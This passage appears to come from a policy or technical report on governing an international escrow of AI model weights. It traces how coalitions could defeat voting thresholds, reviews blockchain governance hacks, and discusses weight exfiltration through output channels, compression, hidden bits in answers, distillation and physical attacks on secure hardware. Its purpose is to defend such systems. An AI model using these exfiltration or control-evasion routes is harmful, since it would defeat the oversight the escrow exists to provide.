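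In the draft, re-keying can lead to release, and admitting members can lead to re-keying, destruction or release. Replacing the machine's code can lead to any action, because new code can do anything. Inference might also lead to release, if a state could reconstruct the weights by using the model.

The founders can then follow the arrows backwards from release to find every action that leads to it. The effective threshold for release is the lowest threshold among these actions and release itself. An action that leads to another must therefore need at least as many approvals as the other does. The secret extension that Aarne and Petrie describe breaks this rule, because one state's signature is enough to escape restrictions that three states approved.

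Analysts of blockchain networks already do something similar. L2BEAT's *Permissions section* tells them to trace each power through any intermediate programs to the people who hold it, and to add up the delays along the way. If a wallet can change a program by one route with a seven-day delay and another with none, the analysts list both routes. They also consider grouping wallets that have the same members and threshold, such as the three that Arbitrum's council uses. An escrow's founders should likewise count two agencies of one government as a single member.

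*When Answering Is Administering* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents, recounts that access control specialists distinguish the right to use a power from the right to assign it to others. An inference grant allows use of the model, while admitting members and re-keying change who controls it. The draft requires five approvals for both an inference grant and an admission, although only the admission gives a coalition more votes.

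### Can a computer find every route?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied a general version of this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They described a computer system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or other object, and a list of rights in each cell. A command checks that certain rights are present before it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users and objects. The safety problem is to determine whether any sequence of commands can put a particular right in a cell that did not contain it before.

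An owner can always give a right away, so the answer would usually be trivially yes. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggested removing the trusted users from the table before running the test. The equivalent for an escrow is to assume that no state outside the coalition approves anything.

They proved that no algorithm can solve the safety problem for every system. Their proof builds a system that simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each user represents one cell of the tape, and the rights record the symbols and the machine's current state. A certain right leaks exactly when the Turing machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict whether this will happen for every Turing machine.

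The imitation must be able to create new users without limit, since the tape may keep growing. In an escrow, admitting a member corresponds to creating a user. If a system cannot create users or objects, an algorithm can solve the problem, but may take impractically long for large systems.

According to *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025), Tripunitara and Li later resolved ambiguities in the original definitions and corrected errors in widely circulated proofs. Some restricted systems are much easier to check. *The Design and Demonstration of an Actor-Based, Application-Aware Access Control Evaluation Framework* (2013) notes that Lipton and Snyder found one that can be checked in time proportional to its size.

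An escrow of nine states is small enough to check exhaustively if the founders limit its growth, for example by capping membership at 12. If every vote counts equally, all that matters about membership is how many members support the coalition and how many oppose it, which gives 91 combinations. Each of the five thresholds in the draft can be anything from 1 to 12. That makes about 23 million possible situations, few enough for an ordinary laptop to search.

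This search cannot cover new code for the enforcing machine, because a new program might contain an action that nobody thought to include.

### How five states can defeat the draft

The following routes assume that the enforcing machine works correctly and nobody breaks into it. As in the earlier design, the machine holds one part of the data key, and any five of the nine members can reconstruct the other part from their shares. The members also hold recovery shares, any eight of which can open the weights without the machine.

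Re-keying is the shorter route. Six states vote to re-key with a new release threshold of six. The machine rebuilds the data key from its own part and five members' shares, then deals new recovery shares that any six holders can combine. The six states combine their shares and get the weights. Two states could have blocked a release before the vote, but blocking one now takes four, and only three are outside the coalition.

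Admission works with even fewer states. Five states admit three allies, which brings the membership to 12. Release still needs 8 approvals, and the coalition now has 8. The four other founders can't stop it, since blocking an 8-of-12 vote takes five members. The machine accepts the eight signatures because they are valid and come from current members.

Founders could try to prevent this by requiring a fraction of the members instead of a fixed number. If release needs eight ninths of the members, it can pass only when opponents make up at most one ninth. With four opponents, the coalition of five would have to admit 27 allies, which would expand the escrow to 36 members and give the coalition 32 votes. The table shows how many allies a coalition needs under different rules.

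| Founders in the coalition | Allies needed, fixed count of 8 | Allies needed, three quarters of members | Allies needed, eight ninths of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 7 | 27 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Finding 27 friendly governments would be difficult and conspicuous. If the rules let bodies other than states join, the task would be much easier, because the coalition could admit its own ministries and research institutes. Setting the threshold as a fraction of the membership therefore makes it slower to reach by admitting allies, but still possible.

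The coalition can also combine the two routes by admitting allies and then re-keying. Under the draft's fixed counts, five states need to admit only one ally to get the six votes for re-keying, and they can then lower the release threshold to six. This also works if the thresholds are fractions. If re-keying takes two thirds of the members and release takes eight ninths, the five states can admit three allies, re-key with 8 of 12 votes and lower the release threshold. Without re-keying, they would have to admit 27 allies to reach eight ninths.

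| Action | Threshold in the draft | Effective threshold | Shortest route for five states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext release | 8 | 5 | Admit one ally, re-key, release |
| Destruction | 7 | 5 | Admit two allies, then vote |
| Re-keying | 6 | 5 | Admit one ally, then vote |
| Admission of a member | 5 | 5 | Vote |
| Inference grant | 5 | 5 | Vote |

Four states cannot begin any of these routes, because every action needs at least five approvals. Five determined states can use them to take any action, even though the draft lists four different thresholds.

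### Expelling opponents and replacing the code

The draft has no threshold for removing a member. If five states could do it, they could defeat a fractional threshold by expelling the four opponents, which would give them five of five votes. Expulsion alone would not defeat a fixed count of eight, since five states still could not cast eight votes, but a fixed count is more vulnerable than a fraction to the admission of new members.

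The founders could require a release to have at least eight votes and the support of at least eight ninths of the members. The five states would then have to expel three opponents and admit three allies, which would give them eight of nine votes. A higher threshold for removal would not help if admission still took only five votes. If removal took seven votes, for example, the coalition could admit two allies first and then start expelling opponents.

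Replacing the machine's code is a more direct route because it needs no admissions or expulsions. Even if an update takes eight approvals, members need to know that the code they approved is the code the machine will run. In May 2023 an attacker took over the governance of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. According to *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on organisations that govern themselves through blockchain votes, the attacker's proposal copied one that voters had already accepted but added a way to destroy its own code. After the vote, the attacker destroyed the approved program and put a malicious one in its place.

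An escrow could prevent this by having members sign a fingerprint of the complete program. The machine would not load anything with a different fingerprint, including extra code that an approved program tried to download later.

### The Parity wallets

Wallets made by Parity, an Ethereum software company, required signatures from several owners. They failed twice in 2017 because someone could change the owners or the code too easily. Each wallet was a small program that passed most of its work to a library, a separate program that all the wallets used.

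The library contained a command for setting up a new wallet, with a list of owners and the number of signatures it needed. Anyone could use this command, even on a wallet that already had owners. In July 2017 an attacker used it to steal 153,037 ether, worth about $30 million, from three wallets. Palladino (2017), a developer at OpenZeppelin, explained that each theft took two transactions. The first made the attacker the only owner and set the threshold to one signature, and the second took the ether.

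The attacker exploited faulty code and did not deceive the owners, but the attack followed the same pattern as the routes through the draft schedule. Although the owners had set a threshold for spending, the attacker could change who the owners were without any of their approvals, so the effective threshold for spending was zero.

Parity released a corrected library the next day, in which the set-up command worked only on a wallet that had no owners yet. But the library was itself a program on the blockchain, and nobody had set it up. On 6 November a user called devops199 ran the command on the library, became its owner and destroyed it. Every wallet that depended on the library stopped working, even though the wallet owners still had their keys. The user wrote "I accidentally killed it" in a GitHub post titled *anyone can kill your contract*.

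OpenZeppelin's *Parity Wallet Hack Reloaded* estimated that more than 500,000 ether, worth about $150 million, might be lost. Later coverage put the frozen amount at $172 million. The owners could no longer move the money, though nobody had stolen it.

Three months earlier, in August, a contributor had suggested that Parity run the set-up command when it installed the library, according to the company's account quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Parity Publishes Post Mortem on devops199 Hack that Froze $172 Million*. Parity treated this as a convenience and planned to include it in a later regular update. The law firm Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* describes the suggestion as a warning about the flaw that Parity failed to heed.

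Faulty code also caused the second failure. The owners' thresholds didn't matter, because all the wallets depended on a program that a stranger could control. Escrow machines in several countries would have a similar weakness if they all relied on one component to check votes. The founders should include such components in the action graph, along with whoever can change them.

### A takeover with borrowed votes

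Beanstalk, a project that issued a cryptocurrency meant to hold a steady value, lost its funds in April 2022 to someone who acquired votes very quickly. Anyone could get votes by depositing certain assets, and the votes counted immediately. An emergency procedure allowed two thirds of the votes to carry out a proposal submitted at least 24 hours earlier.

The attacker submitted a proposal and waited out the 24 hours. The attacker then took a flash loan, which needs no collateral but which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) reports that the loan was worth about $1 billion and gave the attacker about 80 percent of the votes. The attacker voted, emptied the project's funds and repaid the loan before the transaction ended.

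The project's developers, Beanstalk Farms, reported in *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) that the attacker stole about $77 million of users' assets. Feichtinger and colleagues put the total damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

The threshold failed because the attacker held more than two thirds of the votes under Beanstalk's rules. The proposal's description claimed that it would donate money to Ukraine, but the attacker did not need to persuade anyone to vote for it. Admitting allies to an escrow would work the same way, except that gaining the new votes would take months of diplomacy instead of seconds.

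The 24-hour delay did not help because it started when the attacker submitted the proposal, before the attacker had the votes. During the delay, other members could see the proposal but not the majority that would later pass it.

Feichtinger and colleagues examined 28 incidents in organisations of this kind and found that 14 involved someone gaining or already holding a large number of votes. Nine exploited interfaces or human behaviour, nine exploited faulty code, and four involved bribery; some incidents fell into more than one group. An escrow of states would be less exposed to a sudden purchase of votes, because existing members must approve each newcomer. Its main danger is that the members who approve newcomers are the ones who want the weights.

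### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by getting its own signers to approve a change to the wallet that held the money. It was a Safe wallet that needed at least three signatures. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains how the attackers gained control of a computer belonging to a developer of Safe's website and inserted malicious code in the site. The code acted only when someone at Bybit was signing a transaction. It showed the signers a routine transfer but sent a different transaction to their devices for signature.

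The wallet stored the address of the program that controlled it. The substituted transaction ran a command written by the attackers, with the wallet's full authority. The command was named "transfer", but instead of moving money it replaced the stored address with that of the attackers' own program. The attackers then controlled the wallet and took 401,347 ether, along with other assets, without needing more signatures from Bybit.

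The wallet's threshold worked as designed, because the wallet received enough genuine signatures. According to a statement from the Safe Ecosystem Foundation, outside investigators found no vulnerability in the wallet's own code. Instead, an altered website deceived the signers with a false screen. A higher threshold might not have prevented this, since the website could have shown a fourth or fifth signer the same screen.

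But the wallet's design made the deception much more damaging. The same signatures that approved payments could also hand over control of the wallet. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit needed only a simple wallet for making payments, not one that could run arbitrary programs. With such a wallet, an attacker could still have tricked the signers into sending a payment to the wrong place, but not into replacing the wallet's code.

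An escrow can similarly leave out powers it does not need. Rivas and colleagues also recommend devices that display each transaction in readable form, and they suggest an internal service that checks it against set policies. In an escrow, each government could read the proposal on a device from its own supplier before signing, so that one compromised program could not show all nine a false version.

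### Equal thresholds for changes of power

The simplest repair is to require at least eight approvals for every action that changes who holds power. In the draft, that means admission, removal, rule changes, new code, and any re-keying that changes the holders or the threshold. A group of five to seven states could then no longer change the rules to get a release. This closes every route described above, as long as the machine is secure and the signers understand what they are approving.

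Shared accounts on the Aptos blockchain follow the same principle as Safe's wallets, but Aptos' *multisig_account* describes a way around the threshold that the owners might overlook. If they convert an ordinary account into a shared one, the old private key still controls the account until they separately cancel it, so whoever has that key can act alone. An escrow would have the same problem if the engineers who installed its machine kept an administrator's password.

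A fixed number of required votes also gives less protection when members admit newcomers in good faith. Suppose eight of nine founders admit a tenth state and release still takes eight votes. Seven founders and the newcomer can now release the weights, even if the eighth founder who voted for admission opposes release. To avoid this, the machine should raise the threshold each time it adds a member.

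The main drawback is that any two states could keep out a new member indefinitely or protect each other from expulsion. If one member's government fell in a coup, a single ally could prevent that member's removal, whether or not the member could vote on it.

Part of this drawback is avoidable. A smaller vote could still be enough for members to replace their shares with new ones if the holders and the threshold stay the same, because this gives nobody more power. The machine can check both conditions. Six states, or even five, could then respond quickly to a suspected leak, while a change of holders would still take eight.

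Disagreement can also stop routine work in Aptos's design. Its accounts process proposals in order, and a proposal leaves the queue only when enough owners approve it or enough reject it. If approval and rejection each took eight of nine votes, a proposal with seven in favour and two against would hold up everything behind it until someone changed their vote. An escrow could avoid this by letting undecided proposals expire.

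### Vetoes that admission cannot dilute

The founders could instead fix the number of members who can block a release. If any two members can always do so, the four opponents of a five-state coalition keep their veto no matter how many allies the coalition admits. The threshold then rises with the membership, for example from 8 of 9 to 11 of 12 when three members join.

This makes release harder as the escrow grows. If each member has a one in ten chance of being unavailable, as in the earlier illustration, a vote that needs 8 of 9 members fails a little more than one time in five, and a vote that needs 11 of 12 fails about one time in three. A coalition could also abuse the rule by admitting two states that would block every release.

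Giving the veto only to the founders would prevent that. The UN Security Council grew from 11 members to 15 in 1965, and its five permanent members kept their vetoes. In an escrow, any two founders could block a release, while newcomers would vote only on other matters.

The founders could enforce this veto through key shares instead of the machine's program. If the machine had no command for releasing the weights, a release under the rules would require eight of the founders' recovery shares. An ally admitted by five states would get a vote but no recovery share. Issuing new recovery shares, or changing the code that controls how they are issued, would still have to require eight approvals.

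A founder's veto offers little protection if the other members can expel that founder. System R, an early database system, let only the person who had granted a privilege revoke it. A similar rule in an escrow would let members expel only the states they had admitted, so no one could expel a founder. But a founder could then keep its veto after a coup, or long after it had stopped contributing. Newcomers might also refuse to help pay for a model they could never have an equal say over.

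Blockchain organisations sometimes protect a minority by letting it leave with its share of the money. Feichtinger and colleagues report that many members of one such organisation, NounsDAO, left this way. This does not work for weights, because a departing state cannot take four ninths of a useful model, and giving it a complete copy would be a release.

### Waiting periods for new members

Another repair is to make new members wait before they can vote on a release. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* similarly proposes that blockchain organisations give more weight to votes held for longer. This would have prevented the Beanstalk attack, since the attacker held the votes for only a moment.

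Under the draft schedule, a waiting period that withheld only a newcomer's vote on release would achieve nothing, because the shortest route to release uses the newcomer's vote on re-keying. The waiting period would have to cover every action that changes power. Changing its length would also have to require eight votes, or five states could shorten it to a day.

Even then, a coalition can wait out the period. If it lasts two years, five states that admit three allies today can release the weights two years from now. The opponents gain time to negotiate or to persuade one of the allies to change sides, but they do not regain their veto. Honest newcomers also have to share the costs during the period without a full vote.

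A narrower rule would fix the list of voters when each vote begins. In November 2023 this helped a group of investors called Indexed Finance. An attacker bought enough votes to pass a proposal that would have taken the group's remaining funds. But the members were already voting on a rival proposal to lock the funds away permanently, and the attacker's new votes did not count on that one. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, the attacker settled for about $10,000. For an escrow, this rule would keep a coalition from adding allies midway through a release vote, but the coalition could admit them first and then propose the release.

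### Timelocks on changes of power

A timelock would delay each admission, removal or re-keying until, say, 30 days after its approval. The machine should start the delay for a release only after the latest change to the members or thresholds has taken effect. Otherwise, a coalition could propose an admission and a release together and let both delays run at once, which would give the other members much less warning than consecutive delays.

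Four states that learn of a hostile admission can negotiate during the delay, but under the draft they cannot cancel the admission. The founders could let any two states cancel it, as in the earlier example of a delayed re-keying.

Notices of proposed changes also help only if someone reads them. In 2023 an attacker tested whether anyone was watching Synthetify, a largely abandoned blockchain project, by submitting more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months. Each had a seven-day voting period, and nobody but the attacker voted. The attacker then hid a command to take the funds in another proposal, which passed without opposition. Governments would probably watch an escrow more closely, but a coalition could still hide one important change among many routine software updates.

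The delay also applies to changes the members need urgently. If a thief stole several key shares, a 30-day wait before changing the holders would give the thief a month to steal more. Letting the members skip the wait would solve that, but skipping it should require at least eight approvals, or the coalition could skip it too.

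## Can permission to run the model be turned into possession of its weights?

Requiring eight approvals for every change of power still leaves one possible route to release, because five states can approve an inference grant. If running the model lets a state obtain the weights, the effective threshold for release is five again. A state could try to copy the weights out of the enforcing machine, reconstruct them from the model's outputs, or train another model on those outputs (distillation). An escrow can make copying and reconstruction very slow, provided nobody tampers with the hardware. It can do much less about distillation, although that produces only an imitation of the model.

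### Limits on outgoing data

An inference grant puts decrypted weights in the machine's memory and opens a connection to the outside, both of which a thief needs. A thief who had broken into the machine could send the weights out over the connection that carries the model's answers.

One defence is to make that connection slow, because weights are enormous compared with text. A 2024 proposal, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, suggested that a cap on total uploads might protect the weights even from an attacker who fully controlled the servers. The arithmetic is simple:

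time = size / rate

One terabyte is 10^12 bytes. At 100 kilobytes (10^5 bytes) a second, it takes 10^7 seconds to leave, or about 116 days.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages, or 5,000 words, a day. That is about 30 kilobytes, so the same connection, at 100 kilobytes a second, could still serve about 288,000 users.

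Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it works even if nobody notices the theft. Anthropic's own version, which it described in 2025 as preliminary, restricts outbound traffic and can block it when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company expected its limits to become low enough to make it very difficult for a thief to remove the weights before being caught.

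The draft by Thiergart and colleagues attaches the condition that the weights must be much larger than the outputs that legitimately need to leave. Otherwise the operator needs other controls. An escrow that served a few thousand officials would easily meet this condition, but one that served the businesses of nine countries might not. If the machine sent out a terabyte of answers a day, a thief who used the whole connection could remove a terabyte of weights in one day.

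The cap also has to cover all the machines together. Three machines, each sending 100 kilobytes a second, could send different parts of the file and finish in 39 days. Even then, a rate cap only delays the theft. At 100 kilobytes a second, 259 gigabytes can leave during a 30-day grant, so four grants in a row would be enough for the whole terabyte. The members therefore also need to cap the total data that leaves over the model's useful life.

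### How compression shortens the time

A thief can also shrink the weights before sending them. Brown and colleagues estimate that thieves could compress weights 16 to 100 times, because they can run a costly restoration afterwards that would be impractical for a company serving users. In one test, they compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After restoration, its accuracy on a general-knowledge test was only 1.6 percent lower. The evidence for higher ratios comes mostly from how closely the compressed weights of larger models matched the originals, and nobody has shown this for a frontier model.

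The table applies these ratios to one terabyte of weights stored at 16 bits per number. Weights already stored at 8 bits would shrink by only half as much.

| Cap on outgoing data | Users who could each receive ten pages a day | Time to steal, uncompressed | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes a second | 288,000 | 116 days | 7 days | 28 hours |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 28,800 | 3.2 years | 72 days | 12 days |
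| 1 kilobyte a second | 2,880 | 32 years | 2 years | 116 days |

Without any monitoring, the machine would have to send out less than 10 gigabytes in total to be safe against 100-fold compression of the weights. That would give about 900 officials ten pages each a day for a year. The machine could serve more people by compressing its answers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) asked a model for a shorter version of each answer and then compressed the text, which together reduced the answers to about 3 percent of their original size. At that rate, 10 gigabytes could serve roughly thirty times as many people.

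### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

If the members want a higher cap, they have to check what leaves the machine. A thief who controls the machine could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of normal-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to limit this. A language model picks each token partly at random, and a number called a seed determines the random choices. A trusted second computer can therefore process the same prompt with the same seed and check whether the tokens match. Small numerical differences between computers cause some mismatches even when nobody has tampered with the output, so the check has to tolerate a few.

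On a model with 30 billion parameters, this check reduced the information a thief could extract through the answers to less than 0.5 percent of what they could otherwise carry. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model with 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. But the second computer needs its own copy of the weights, so an escrow would have another machine to protect.

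The 2025 method scores individual tokens but does not include a way to combine the scores over time. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the simplest choice, an alarm at the first dangerous-looking token. It missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed and raised a false alarm on every honest stream of answers. Their own method combines evidence from many answers. It caught all of those attacks on four models, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms in the tests.

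A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch, and a host that had broken into the machine might well know it. The new method detected such a thief at 0.026 hidden bits per token on one model, but on another it failed to detect 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers. A leak that slow is still a poor way to steal a whole model. At 100 kilobytes of text a second, or about 25,000 tokens, leaking one terabyte of weights would take more than 300 years, or more than three years if the weights were compressed to a hundredth of their size.

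But Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that slow leaks can still carry small secrets, and the escrow's data key is only 32 bytes long. At 0.030 bits per token, it would fit in about 8,400 tokens, or around a dozen pages. If every member keeps a copy of the encrypted weights in its own data centre, a member that received the key this way could decrypt its copy without taking any weights from the machine. No output cap that allows useful answers could prevent this.

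The computer that writes the answers should therefore never hold the data key. A separate device could decrypt the weights and pass them on without releasing the key. It would also have to guard the machine's part of the key, because five members could combine that part with their shares.

The members would also want to confirm that the host had not removed the cap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all traffic at the point where a data centre connects to the outside network. Several rival members could measure the traffic there with their own equipment, without relying on the host's figures.

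### Reconstructing the weights from outputs

A state might instead try to calculate the weights from the model's answers, without breaking into anything. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact final layer of two small commercial OpenAI models this way for less than $20 in fees. Their method needed numerical details about the probability of each token, which the service supplied along with the text. OpenAI and Google then restricted those details.

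The final layer is a small part of a large model, and no public result appears to have recovered all the weights of a large language model this way. An escrow can make the task harder by returning only text. The cap on total data also helps, because outputs can't reveal more information than they contain. If the weights compress to 500 gigabytes, an exact copy would require at least 500 gigabytes of outputs, though a rough copy would require less.

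### Training another model on the outputs

In distillation, the user collects many of the model's answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Neither a secure machine nor a check for hidden data will stop this, because it uses the answers themselves. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude without permission.

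| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding and computer vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning and grading of answers |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

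The US government made a broader accusation in September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six firms and alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens from American models. The same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract the reasoning that its models keep out of their final answers. According to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI linked part of that campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

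A cap that protects the weights would barely slow a campaign of this size. If each of the 16 million answers Anthropic counted were 4 kilobytes, or about 1,000 tokens, they would total 64 gigabytes, which could leave the machine in just over a week at 100 kilobytes a second. Even a total allowance of 10 gigabytes would permit 2.5 million such answers, more than sixteen times DeepSeek's number.

### How much the copies gained

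The disclosures do not measure how much the copies improved. NSA, CISA and FBI say in their advisory that distillation made development significantly faster and cheaper, but they give no test scores. They also allege that Moonshot used significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot would have had at most about five weeks of access before it released Kimi K3, allowing for the June suspension. In the July government test, Kimi K3 was still far behind the best closed models at exploiting software.

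Controlled experiments also show uneven gains. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on worked solutions from three commercial models. It then scored between 52 and 55 percent on a test of school arithmetic problems, compared with 3 percent when trained on questions and answers alone. On a harder mathematics test, the same training raised its score from 11 percent to between 12 and 16 percent. A larger model might have learned more. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) adds that a copy can match the original's headline score but lose other abilities that made the original reliable.

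Defences against distillation have had little effect so far. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine defence settings on three benchmarks, and only one of the 27 combinations substantially reduced what the student model learned. In that case, removing the original model's reasoning steps cut the benefit of distillation on a mathematics test by more than half. The experiment used an unsophisticated attacker and two related models, and other pairs of models might give different results. An escrow could also withhold the reasoning to save bandwidth, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest, but users would then have less information for checking answers.

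Companies also look for suspicious patterns, such as huge numbers of similar prompts about one skill. An escrow could identify its users more easily than Anthropic can, because they would be governments with named grants. Those governments would not want rivals to read their requests, so the machine could check for patterns itself and report only warnings. The advisory suggests that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. That would work badly here, because no state would rely on a machine that might give it deliberately misleading answers.

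Distillation matters more when access to the model is restricted, as it was for Mythos 5, because an inference grant may be a state's only chance to collect the model's answers. If the developer already sells public access, an escrow gives a determined state little it could not get elsewhere. The state would also need enough advanced chips to train a copy on the model's answers.

The other members cannot take back an imitation, just as they cannot take back released weights. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil. Anthropic says the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. So even if the members keep the threshold for the weights at eight, five states may be able to pass on some of the model's abilities permanently.

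### Physical access to the machine

The state that hosts the machine may find it easier to attack the hardware physically than to use any of these options. While the model runs, the chips protect the weights with confidential computing, which encrypts the data in memory so that the host's software cannot read it. In 2025 researchers disclosed practical attacks that use physical access to the hardware to extract secrets from this kind of protection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that fixing the main weakness requires changing the processor. It also notes that machines in tightly guarded sites are harder to attack, because the attacker has to reach the hardware.

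Manufacturers had never promised protection against such attacks. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, customers must trust whoever physically hosts the machine, though AMD has begun to address some physical attacks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that Nvidia's protection for AI chips also does not cover sophisticated physical attacks.

This may be acceptable for a cloud company that would lose its customers if it attacked their data. It is much less acceptable for a state that wants the weights and has a national laboratory to help it. Once five states had approved a grant, the host could try to take the weights from the running machine without another vote. A bandwidth cap would not prevent this, since the host could take the weights out on a disk. If the attack worked, the effective threshold for release during any grant would be 1.

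Better hardware could close this gap. Gekker and colleagues describe a secure weight module as specialised, tamper-resistant hardware that protects weights against theft or misuse. For an escrow, the module would be useful if it sealed the computing chips and their memory inside the protected casing, along with the key and the bandwidth cap. Thiergart and colleagues explain that protecting the key alone is not enough, because the chips have to work on unencrypted data and tamper protection must cover every place where that data appears. A module that detected tampering could erase the data.

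Such hardware will take years to develop, and the task force behind the draft is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Until then, an escrow would depend on guards and inspectors from rival members.

### Terms for a lower threshold

Five approvals can be enough to grant inference if the machine enforces certain terms on every grant and changing those terms takes as many approvals as releasing the weights. These terms protect the weights, but they limit distillation only by reducing the number of answers the model gives.

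The most important term is a cap on how much data can leave the machines. The cap should apply to all machines and all grants combined, because members could pool what they received. Renewing a grant must not reset the total. The right cap depends on how far thieves can compress the weights and how well the members can detect hidden data, so the founders should expect to revise it.

Each grant should also expire, so that the members can decline to renew it if researchers find a better way to steal or reconstruct weights. A 30-day grant would give them that choice every month. Expiry does nothing about answers that a state has already collected.

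The machine should run the model only at approved sites. Adding a site must require eight approvals, because otherwise five states could move the machine to a building they controlled and attack it there. Attestation can confirm which code a machine is running but not who has physical access to it, so inspectors would have to verify the location.

A grant should not include fine-tuning, which is further training on the user's own data. Fine-tuning could remove the model's safeguards and would make theft harder to detect. The 2025 check confirms that answers came from the model as it stands, so it would not catch a model trained to output its own weights. The simplest protection is to leave training software off the machine. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* is testing a possible hardware backup that limits the connections between chips so that they can run a model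 but not train one.

These terms do little against distillation, so the founders still have to decide how dangerous an imitation would be. If they think even a partial copy of the model's abilities could do as much harm as the weights, inference should require eight approvals too.

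## Should suspending or destroying the escrow be easier than using it?

Limits on outgoing data do not help if the model itself proves dangerous while a state is using it. The members would then need to suspend or destroy it. The draft schedule requires seven approvals for destruction and gives no figure for suspension. A low threshold for either action protects against misuse, but it makes access less certain for members that joined to secure it.

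### The case for easy stopping

Users usually lose some days of work when a suspension is needless, but suspending too late may allow irreversible harm. If a justified suspension prevents 100 times as much harm as a needless one causes, suspending is worthwhile whenever there is more than about a 1 in 100 chance that it is justified.

The first sign of danger may also reach only one or two members. One member's intelligence service might learn that a user is designing a weapon with the model, but be unable to share the evidence without exposing an agent. If suspension required five approvals, that member would have to reveal its source or persuade four others to take its word, and the user could keep working in the meantime.

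### The case against it

That calculation assumes that whoever raises the alarm believes it. A state could also suspend the model to hurt a rival, or threaten to do so during a negotiation. The threat is most credible from a member that has a comparable model at home, because that member would lose little. In June 2026, users lost access because of one government's order. If any one of nine members could suspend the escrow, its users would depend on nine governments instead of one.

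Petrie and colleagues see value in access that nobody can revoke, because states that fear falling behind in AI might otherwise take military action. Access that any member could stop would reassure these states less. Members that doubted they would keep their access would also have a reason to secretly copy the weights.

Members can also raise false alarms by honest mistake. If each of nine members independently had a 1 percent chance of doing so in any month, and one alarm were enough to stop the model, it would stop needlessly about once a year. Requiring alarms from two members in the same month would reduce this to about once in 24 years. The real improvement would be smaller because allies share intelligence, so the same error could lead several members to raise false alarms.

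### Suspension without destruction

Most of the reasons to make stopping easy apply only to suspension. A suspended machine can clear the weights from its memory and keep the key sealed, so nobody can get more answers from the model. Destruction adds protection only if the members expect the suspension to fail, such as when a thief is about to break in or a later vote might lift it. Destruction also removes any chance to correct a mistake. A small group should therefore be able to suspend the model but not destroy it, much as a single missile crew can inhibit a launch but cannot launch alone.

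The machine should keep counting votes during a suspension. Otherwise, the states that stopped the model could also block a vote to restart it or remove them.

### Keeping a suspension temporary

If any two states can suspend the model for seven days, automatic expiry does little by itself, because the same two could suspend it again every week and deny access permanently.

The founders could let each state support only one suspension a year. Two hostile states could then stop the model for 7 days a year, and four, acting in pairs, could stop it for 14. They could save those days until a rival was under cyberattack, and 14 days is not much less than the 18 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. The limit would also penalise states for honest caution, because a state that raised a false alarm in January could not support a justified suspension in March.

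A threshold that rises with the length of a suspension targets long suspensions more directly. For example, two states might be able to suspend the model for three days, four to extend the suspension to 14 days, and only five to extend it further. Those five would gain little new power, since they could already refuse every new inference grant. But two states could still start a new suspension on the fourth day, so the machine would also have to enforce an interval of, say, 30 days between suspensions.

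If that interval applied to everyone, a state planning to misuse the model could have two allies suspend it for a trivial reason, and no other pair could suspend it during the next 30 days. The interval should therefore apply only to the states that supported the last suspension. Two states could then suspend the model for 3 days in every 33, or 9 percent of the time, and four acting together could suspend it for 14 days in every 44, or 32 percent.

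The machine should also extend any running grant by the length of the suspension. Otherwise, states could use up a 30-day grant by suspending it. None of these rules can stop the host from cutting the power at any time.

### Access that lapses

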